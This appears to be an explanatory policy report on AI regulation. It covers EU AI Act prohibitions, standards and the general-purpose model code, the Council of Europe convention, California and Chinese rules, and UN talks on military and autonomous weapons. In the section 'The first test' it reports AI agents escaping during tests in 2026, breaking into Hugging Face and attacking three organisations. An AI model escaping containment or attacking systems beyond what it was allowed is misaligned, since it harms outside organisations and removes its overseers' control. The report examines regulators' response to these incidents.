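| Social scoring, by governments or companies | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
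| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Software may support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | None, but targeted collection falls outside the ban |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, including for police work |
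| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorist attacks, and suspects in listed crimes |
| Realistic intimate or sexual depictions of an identifiable person without consent (new) | Some medical uses, and edits that reveal nothing more |
| Child sexual abuse material (new) | Work with a legal right to produce it, such as criminal investigations and safety tests |

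The conditions make most of these prohibitions narrower than they sound. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the first in full. To apply it, a regulator has to show that a technique impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they decided differently as a result, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. A shopping app that tricks someone into buying an unwanted phone case would probably not be banned.

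Lawmakers can turn a phrase like "mass surveillance", which UNESCO's recommendation left undefined, into a rule a court can apply. The rule on live identification does this by specifying a technique, a type of place and a user. Police may rely on an exception only if national law allows it, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The exception for suspects covers listed crimes that carry at least four years in prison, according to INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*. This precision leaves gaps. For example, the ban doesn't cover police who run face recognition on recorded footage the next day, though the rules for high-risk systems do. Other laws fill some of the gaps. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) notes that EU data protection law already forbids most use of biometric data to identify individuals, unless an exception such as explicit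 consent applies.

The two new prohibitions also affect how developers design their products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act, a company may not sell a system intended to produce the forbidden material. If users could foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material from an ordinary image generator without significant technical changes, the company must take reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this before selling the generator. These might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Users break the rule only if they set out to create the material.

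Under the amendment, the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images. The amendment therefore bans a use and requires developers to install safeguards, and lawmakers could try the same combination for biological weapons. However, only specialists can judge whether instructions for making a pathogen would work, whereas an inspector can recognize a forbidden picture at once. The amendment also allows safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output, which may be too lenient where a single failure could kill many people.

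A company that breaks Article 5 can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published guidelines on the prohibitions. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that these guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

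There has been little visible enforcement so far. The Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened investigations into AI-generated sexual images, such as those from X's Grok tool, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The new prohibitions did not yet apply, so the investigators had to rely on other laws. In October 2026, twenty months after the first prohibitions took effect, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* described an inquiry that concerns general-purpose models, not the prohibitions in Article 5.

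The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not stop European companies from exporting systems that it prohibits in the EU, a gap noted in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. For example, a company barred from selling emotion-recognition software to an office in Madrid could still sell it to one outside the EU.

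### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the only binding international treaty on AI. The treaty, called the Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. The convention requires its parties to ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

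The convention's obligations are general: each party must provide for transparency, accountability, remedies for rights violations caused by AI, and risk assessment. The convention doesn't prohibit any particular use of AI, but it requires each party to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each party decides for itself which uses those are.

The exemptions are also broad. The convention fully covers public authorities and companies working on their behalf. For other companies, a party can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.

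By Abbott and colleagues' measures, the Council of Europe's AI convention scores high on obligation but low on precision and delegation. Its parties meet to discuss how they are applying it, but no court can rule on a breach. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had done so a year after it opened for signature.

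Even full ratification of the convention would add little protection against the most severe dangers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that the text mentions neither loss of control over AI nor AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The eight jurisdictions in the study that negotiated or signed the convention took on no duty specific to general-purpose AI. No state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia helped negotiate it.

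### From a vague duty to an audit

Most of the AI Act imposes duties rather than prohibitions. Article 9, for instance, requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable", and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. Two companies could interpret these requirements in good faith and do very different things.

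A technical standard fills in the details of a law. A European standard becomes "harmonised" when the Commission accepts it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it has met the corresponding legal duty unless they can show otherwise. The standard is still voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove in another way that it complies with the law.

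Take a program that ranks job applicants. The table follows the duty to manage risk from the law to an inspection.

| Stage | What the provider has to do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Identify the risk that the program unfairly rejects some groups, and reduce it to an acceptable level | Applies from December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| European harmonised standard | Follow set steps, and keep records that show how it judged the risk acceptable | Late |
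| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a company-wide system for assessing and treating AI risks | Published in December 2023; voluntary |
| Audit | Show an auditor the records, and evidence that staff follow them | Available for ISO/IEC 42001 |

Suppose the provider decides before testing that the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women may differ by at most 5 percentage points. In the test, the program shortlists 30 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women, a difference of 6 points, so it fails. An auditor can now check the requirement to "manage the risk" with yes-or-no questions: did the provider set the limit before it saw the result, did the test use a suitable sample, and did somebody correct the program and test it again?

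But if the provider had chosen a limit of 10 points, the same program would have passed. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, leaves such choices to the company. It covers management systems, so auditors examine whether a company has a sound process and follows it. They typically review documents first, then interview staff and sample records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks. The certificate is evidence that the company manages its AI in an orderly way, but it does not certify that any particular product is safe.

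ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard, also defines risk differently from the AI Act. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, while ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, so a lawsuit counts as a risk even if nobody is hurt. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess the consequences of their systems for individuals and society, but European drafters have still been writing a separate risk management standard to fit Article 9 of the Act. An ISO certificate creates no presumption that a company complies with the Act.

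For most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, the EU AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance. Outside assessors mainly review biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A national authority can still inspect a hiring system after it goes on sale.

#### The standards are late

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to prepare standards for the Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* cites this delay and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

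The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards were available, or at a final deadline if that came first. The Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. With fixed dates, slow drafting of the standards cannot automatically postpone the duties. But lawmakers have now moved the dates once, and companies that benefit from delay have a reason to ask for another postponement.

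The delay also has a lasting effect, because a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Each month of delay therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption. EDRi concludes that the amendments weakened the Act and encouraged industry lobbying. The case for postponement is that, without it, companies would have had to spend money complying with duties that nobody had explained, and small companies are the least able to absorb the cost of a wrong guess.

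The prohibitions in Article 5 needed no harmonised standards and took effect on time. This is one advantage of a ban over a duty to manage risk, though courts must still interpret words such as "significant" in the ban's conditions.

#### Who writes them?

Standards committees rely on experts whose employers pay for their time, and large companies can afford to send more of them than charities or universities can. Critics argue that companies therefore write many of the rules they will have to follow. This matters more for AI than for electrical plugs, because deciding how much discrimination a standard should allow is a political question. European consumer groups and trade unions take part in the process, but without the votes that national standards bodies have.

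Companies know how their systems work, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. EU law also provides some checks. The Commission can refuse to publish the reference to a weak standard, or write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver one. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public has a right of access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. But the AI Act mostly leaves technical committees and companies to decide both what level of harm is acceptable and how to measure it. It would be better for lawmakers to set the level and for the committees to work out the measurement.

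### The EU code for general-purpose models

No harmonised standard yet exists for general-purpose models, so a code of practice serves as a substitute. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk based on the computing power used to train it, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

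The chapter names four dangers that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the signatory defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and states which tiers it considers acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, and it may go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

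This gives the EU something close to a red line, with a halt required when it is crossed, but each company decides where its own line is. The code also calls for outside evaluators in many cases and for reports to the Commission's AI Office, so officials can at least question a company's choice. Deadlines for reporting accidents depend on severity. For example, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model. A near miss is less likely to reach the authorities because, according to the mapping, the company itself judges whether the event seriously undermines its case that the model is safe.

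Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk still apply to Meta. Signatories can point to the code as evidence that they comply with the Act, but they get no presumption of conformity, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the legal effect of such codes as limited.

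Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the mapping that have a body to evaluate AI models, only the EU has given that body the power to act on its findings.

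#### The first test

The Commission's first major case could concern the AI agents that escaped during tests in 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

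The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether it covers the incidents. Both happened during tests, and the rules on general-purpose models mainly apply once a company has put a model on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would probably be stronger if the model was already on sale in some form.

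The outcome matters beyond these two companies because, if the exemption covers tests before release, the EU could use its strongest powers only after the stage when some of the worst accidents could happen. Lawmakers would then have to narrow the exemption. The Paris Call took a similar but non-binding step when it extended its shutdown commitment to training and internal use.

### California and China

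California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. China regulates AI services before the public can use them.

| | EU rules on models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 | China's rules on generative AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties fall on developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Services offered to the public in China |
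| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents | Keep out forbidden content; services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment and a filing |
| Can officials stop a model? | Yes, in the EU market | The law creates no general power to do so | Yes, they can suspend a service |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | Depends on which other law the company broke |

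SB 53 turns a company's safety framework into a promise that the state's attorney general can enforce. A company could face a penalty for ignoring a red line it had published, but it could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. It can also rewrite the framework if it explains why. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. However, the mapping cites research that found no duty in SB 53 to report near misses, and no way to combine reports of several small incidents that point to one larger problem.

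The Chinese rules rely on a more exact technical standard than any the EU has for general-purpose models. The 2023 measures on generative AI forbid content that, among other things, endangers national security or promotes discrimination. A technical document from 2024, which later became a national standard, explains how to test for this. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, draws a sample of 1,000 and needs acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. It must also show that the model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones.

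Inspectors can apply those numbers with little dispute, but the standard mostly covers political content, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. A model could pass even if it would greatly help someone design a pathogen. The measures also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public, much as the EU exempts research. China has addressed loss of control mostly in non-binding guidance.

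### What twenty middle powers have enacted

Five researchers examined how much binding law on general-purpose AI exists outside the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. They used an AI model to help extract provisions from the original texts and checked each one themselves. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

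*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85, or 22 percent, are legally binding. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires AI developers to report serious incidents.

Of the 382 provisions, 127 are prohibitions:

| Type of prohibition | Number | Share in binding law |
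|---|---|---|
| Use-based | 90 | About half |
| Capability-based | 24 | About a fifth |
| Outcome-based | 13 | Not reported |

There are roughly 45 binding prohibitions on uses and about five on capabilities, partly because legislatures already had laws against fraud, child abuse and election interference that they could extend to AI. They had no similar law about what a model can do, which is also harder to define. Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns CBRN weapons, none concerns offensive cyber capability, and none sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

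The strictest prohibitions are often the hardest to enforce. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 do not mention any way to detect a breach. Many are in criminal laws or ethical charters, which depend on somebody complaining. Conditional bans are more often part of a regulatory system that already has inspectors.

The study counts each section of a law once, whatever its length, so the totals measure how much governments have written, not how strict the rules are. It leaves out military and national security rules and does not use a random sample of countries. Its categories come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU looks the most complete. Caio Machado, one of its authors, works for The Future Society, which co-leads the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and the study borrows the campaign's definition of a red line. The finding is still awkward for the campaign because it suggests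 that negotiators would have little national law to build on for the most severe dangers.

Companies can also treat guidance as binding when it legally isn't. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence, although the guidance is officially soft law. Regulators can make a norm effective without new legislation, but only for the companies they already supervise, and few regulators supervise AI developers.

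### Do EU rules spread abroad?

When the EU passed its data protection law in 2016, many companies applied it worldwide because running separate systems for Europe would have cost more. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. If it worked for AI, the EU could set red lines for American and Chinese developers without a treaty.

Sceptics argue, according to the mapping, that companies can comply with AI rules one market at a time. Data protection law made companies rebuild the systems that stored their data, but the expensive part of AI is the model, and a company can sell the same model everywhere while writing risk assessments and other documents only for its European customers. The policy analyst Anton Leicht adds that the EU has repeatedly delayed its own law and may find it politically difficult to punish American developers.

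The opposing argument is that the code of practice concerns the model itself. If a developer has to train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, it would have to pay extra to make a less safe version for other markets. The code could then become the worldwide minimum for its signatories. This is plausible for safeguards built in during training, but less so for filters added afterwards, which a company can switch off by country. A company can also release a model later in Europe, or not at all.

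Several countries have adopted the Act's idea of high-risk uses, but no other government in the mapping has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. South Korea comes closest, with a law that imposes duties on developers of very large models. To be covered, a model must reach a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's, be among the most advanced, and pose a severe risk. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside the Korean rules.

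Chile's government drafted a bill on the EU model in 2024. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect it to advance in its present form, and one said that universities, companies and campaign groups had all opposed it at public hearings. Similarly demanding bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had not passed by the end of July 2026. Switzerland has no comparable law, which an expert reviewer attributed to its reliance on the EU law's reach. Swiss companies may follow EU rules to sell to neighbouring countries, but Swiss regulators cannot enforce those rules at home.

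## How far has agreement on military AI got?

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention leave out military AI, so governments have had to deal with it elsewhere. Most nuclear-armed states now say that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, governments have agreed on a text, but not on whether it should become law.

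### Nuclear command

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two countries had never said this together before. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 a US official publicly asked China and Russia to match it.

The Lima statement required little of either side, since neither had to give up a system it was known to want. It doesn't define "control" or "decision", includes no way to check compliance, and doesn't cover AI-guided conventional weapons aimed at the other side's nuclear forces. The 2022 commitment to human involvement was broader, because it covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which probably include assessing radar warnings. Biden left office two months after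 the Lima statement, but in November 2026 Trump and Xi reached their own understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres worries about more than the final order to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 he called integrating AI with nuclear command and communications "a recipe for catastrophe", Xinhua reports. The nuclear powers seem unwilling to let others spell out what their principle requires. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against it.

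### The talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, including blinding lasers. Members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations negotiating with each other.

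In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to such weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Both governments that wanted a ban and those that wanted no new rules could accept the principles.

Fourteen states, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, went further in 2023 and submitted a draft protocol, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The members as a whole were more cautious and told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a UN meeting report (2025). An "instrument" could be a treaty or a voluntary declaration, so this wording put off the main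 dispute. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then wrote a draft known as the rolling text and revised it over the next two and a half years.

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In July 2023 Guterres had asked for a binding instrument by 2026. It would ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate the rest. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since:

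| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| December 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| November 2025, committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |

None of these resolutions prohibits anything. The 2025 resolution called on CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The change in the US vote mattered more than the totals, because the talks in Geneva cannot succeed without the United States. By March 2026, In den Bosch was saying that Guterres's deadline would realistically be missed, ThePrint reported.

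### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most treaty proposals now combine a ban on the autonomous weapons that the drafters consider unacceptable with conditions for using the others.

One of the clearest proposals comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has argued since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A school becomes a lawful target only while soldiers are using it for military purposes, so a machine would have to detect when they left.

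The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has the same structure but prohibits much less.

| | ICRC proposal | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Banned | Use banned if effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require |
| Weapons that target people | Banned | Not banned as a class; attacks on civilians prohibited |
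| Other autonomous weapons | Only against objects that are military by nature, with limits on area, duration and scale | States "should" confine them to military objects within a defined perimeter and limit duration and number of attacks |

The draft's prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. For example, it forbids the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, which the laws of war already forbid whether or not the weapons are autonomous. Under the second part, which is more original, operators should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, and the weapon should not be able to change the main parameters of its mission without a person's involvement.

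The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after the United States and Russia had demanded large changes. On the last day, the two delegations secured the removal of a requirement that people review AI-selected targets, according to a Washington Post account summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that they also had the words "predictable and reliable" deleted during the final 15 hours. According to Xinhua, the two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

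Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute to three years of work, according to an automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria still considered the result a solid basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

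The final text settles the difficult question of what counts as an autonomous weapon. In den Bosch explained on the last day that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. In the UN transcript, he also distinguishes between a group of targets that soldiers have selected, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. A drone sent to find and destroy any tank in a valley therefore counts as autonomous, even though a person chose the valley and the type of target.

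On other points governments accepted the same words while disagreeing about their meaning. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. An international law blog post about the report, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), has the question "Consensus Without Agreement?" at the end of its title.

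### Is a person who clicks "approve" in control?

Campaigners have used the phrase "meaningful human control" since about 2013, and the ICRC still uses it. The December 2025 draft instead required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but neither phrase specifies how much a person has to do.

If software proposed 90 targets an hour and one officer had to approve each strike, the officer would have 40 seconds per target. Opening the images and recording the decision might take 15 of those seconds, leaving 25 for judgement. If the software were wrong about one target in ten and the officer caught two of every three mistakes, three of the nine wrong targets proposed each hour would still be attacked, or 24 in an eight-hour shift.

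These figures are invented, but the pace is plausible. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by an AI system, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its analysts verify targets independently.

The officer in the example formally has control, because no strike happens without their approval. But control should mean that the officer's judgement can change the outcome for good reasons, and 25 seconds is rarely enough to find evidence that the software did not supply. People also tend to trust a machine's suggestion, especially when tired. The draft calls this automation bias and asks states to reduce it. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the software is excellent or the officer has stopped checking.

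An army could test this by mixing known mistakes into the list and counting how many the officer rejects. It could also hire more officers to check the targets. At five minutes per target, each hour's list would take 450 minutes to check, so the army would need eight officers instead of one. That would give up much of the speed it bought the software for, which is probably why no government has proposed a minimum time.

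People can also control a weapon by setting limits before it fires. Ships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and few people object, although nobody approves each shot. The crew decides beforehand when to switch the gun on and what it may fire at. This method works much less well against people, whose legal status can change in a moment if they surrender or are wounded. That difference supports the ICRC's view that weapons that target people need a stricter rule.

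The Geneva text might not apply to the officer's software. If the software only recommends targets and cannot attack without the click, it doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. It does meet the definition if the army can switch off the approval step, because the software can then attack alone. A rule limited to autonomous weapons could therefore fail to cover some of the fastest machine-assisted killing.

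### How a few states can block a text

The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal by formally objecting. By August 2026, over 70 states, 66 of them parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 parties are just over half the membership, which would have been enough to open negotiations under a majority rule but 20 votes short under a two-thirds rule.

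A country can use the consensus rule to obstruct a meeting long before anyone votes on a treaty. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the CCW meeting restricted observers such as campaign groups, so members had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The following year's meeting lasted 31 minutes.

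The consensus rule also affects the content of a text. The rolling text stated that nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus", so every paragraph remained open until the last evening. A government that wants a treaty could lose three years of work if talks fail, so it usually gives way to one that is content with no agreement. Other governments that share an objection can keep quiet and let the one that raises it take the blame.

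The same thing happened at the review conference in November 2026, where members had to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The talks broke down on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relies on a Guardian report. The Guardian report and Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attribute the failure to Russia. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. Both accounts can be true, because Russia raised procedural objections and the United States wanted voluntary norms.

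The experts got two more years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, and members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that it was not a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new task is somewhat more ambitious than formulating "elements", but Russia or the United States can block the text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

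Supporters could take the issue outside the CCW, as the campaign against landmines did, or to the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 by 154 votes to 3 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Russia says that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. It has a point, because a treaty written without the main military powers would not bind them. But a CCW protocol would not bind a state that refused to ratify it either. States that block a protocol probably worry that a treaty could create a stigma even for those that stay out.

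### Voluntary declarations

Two other efforts avoid the consensus rule because each state chooses whether to sign. They also cover military uses of AI beyond weapons, such as intelligence and logistics.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It asks states to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control in nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that passage before other governments endorsed the declaration in November 2023.

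The Netherlands and South Korea started the other effort, a series of meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where companies and researchers take part alongside governments. The 2024 meeting in Seoul produced a document that did mention human control over nuclear weapons.

| | US-led declaration | REAIM meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One list of measures that states can endorse | A new document at each meeting |
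| Support | Over 50 states | About 60 in The Hague (2023), about 60 in Seoul (2024), 35 in A Coruña, Spain (2026) |
| United States | Leads it | Signed the first two |
| China | Has not endorsed it | Signed only the first |
| Prohibitions on particular weapons | None | None |

The American declaration is more precise about what an army should do, though the REAIM meetings briefly had a wider membership. Neither now has a firm sponsor in Washington. In June 2026, President Trump ordered that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days, but the government had not published an update by late September, Xinhua reports. Several provisions of the old directive, including human checks on autonomous systems, resemble provisions that US diplomats had removed in Geneva. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had also tried to make Anthropic drop its ban on fully autonomous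 weapons.

### Is new law needed?

Supporters of a ban argue that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argues again for a specific prohibition on weapons that target people. Another, more practical argument is that if an autonomous weapon kills a family, a court might convict nobody, because the commander may not have foreseen it and the programmer may have worked on the software years earlier. Austria adds that without common rules each country will interpret the law differently.

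Russia replies that the laws of war already apply in full and that it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that people must control these weapons, but wants each state to choose how. It also expects the weapons to reduce harm, which they might well do if they aim more accurately than a frightened soldier.

Russia is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, since attacking civilians is a crime with any weapon. But it sets no limit on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. States also have different legal obligations. Türkiye pointed out in Geneva that it has not joined the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons, and neither has the United States. The claim about accuracy is a reason to build better weapons, not a reason to leave them unsupervised.

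Under a ban on targeting people, a drone could attack a tank and kill its crew, but could not attack the soldiers walking beside it. An army facing mostly infantry would find such a ban hard to accept, and soldiers might be safer outside their vehicles than in them.

The use of AI in war has strengthened the arguments both for and against a treaty. Supporters no longer have to rely on forecasts. Guterres told the Security Council in November that today's wars had become "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting". But armies have also learned from these wars how useful autonomy is. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is much harder to stop. States agreed the protocol on blinding lasers before armies depended on the weapon, and it is probably too late to do that for autonomous drones.

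The technology is also cheap. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones with Betaflight, free flight-control software, and that armed groups such as Islamic State have used commercial drones for almost a decade. Governments could not remove such parts from the market without harming civilian users. They could still limit where their own armies send autonomous weapons, for how long and against what, and the part of the Geneva text calling for regulation by states includes those limits.

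## Why do rival states and companies find it hard to agree?

Two rivals can both prefer a limit on AI and still fail to keep one. Whether they keep it depends on what each would gain by going ahead while the other held back, and on how much each trusts the other. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows that a small change in those gains can decide whether agreement is possible.

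### A race with two versions

Suppose two governments must each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one of them.

| Its own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

In the version where racing against a restrained rival is worth 3, mutual restraint is worth 4, perhaps because a hurried and dangerous system would also harm the country that built it. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when p is two thirds or more. At 80 percent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. At 50 percent, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so two governments that would both rather stop will both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters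 who need one another to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

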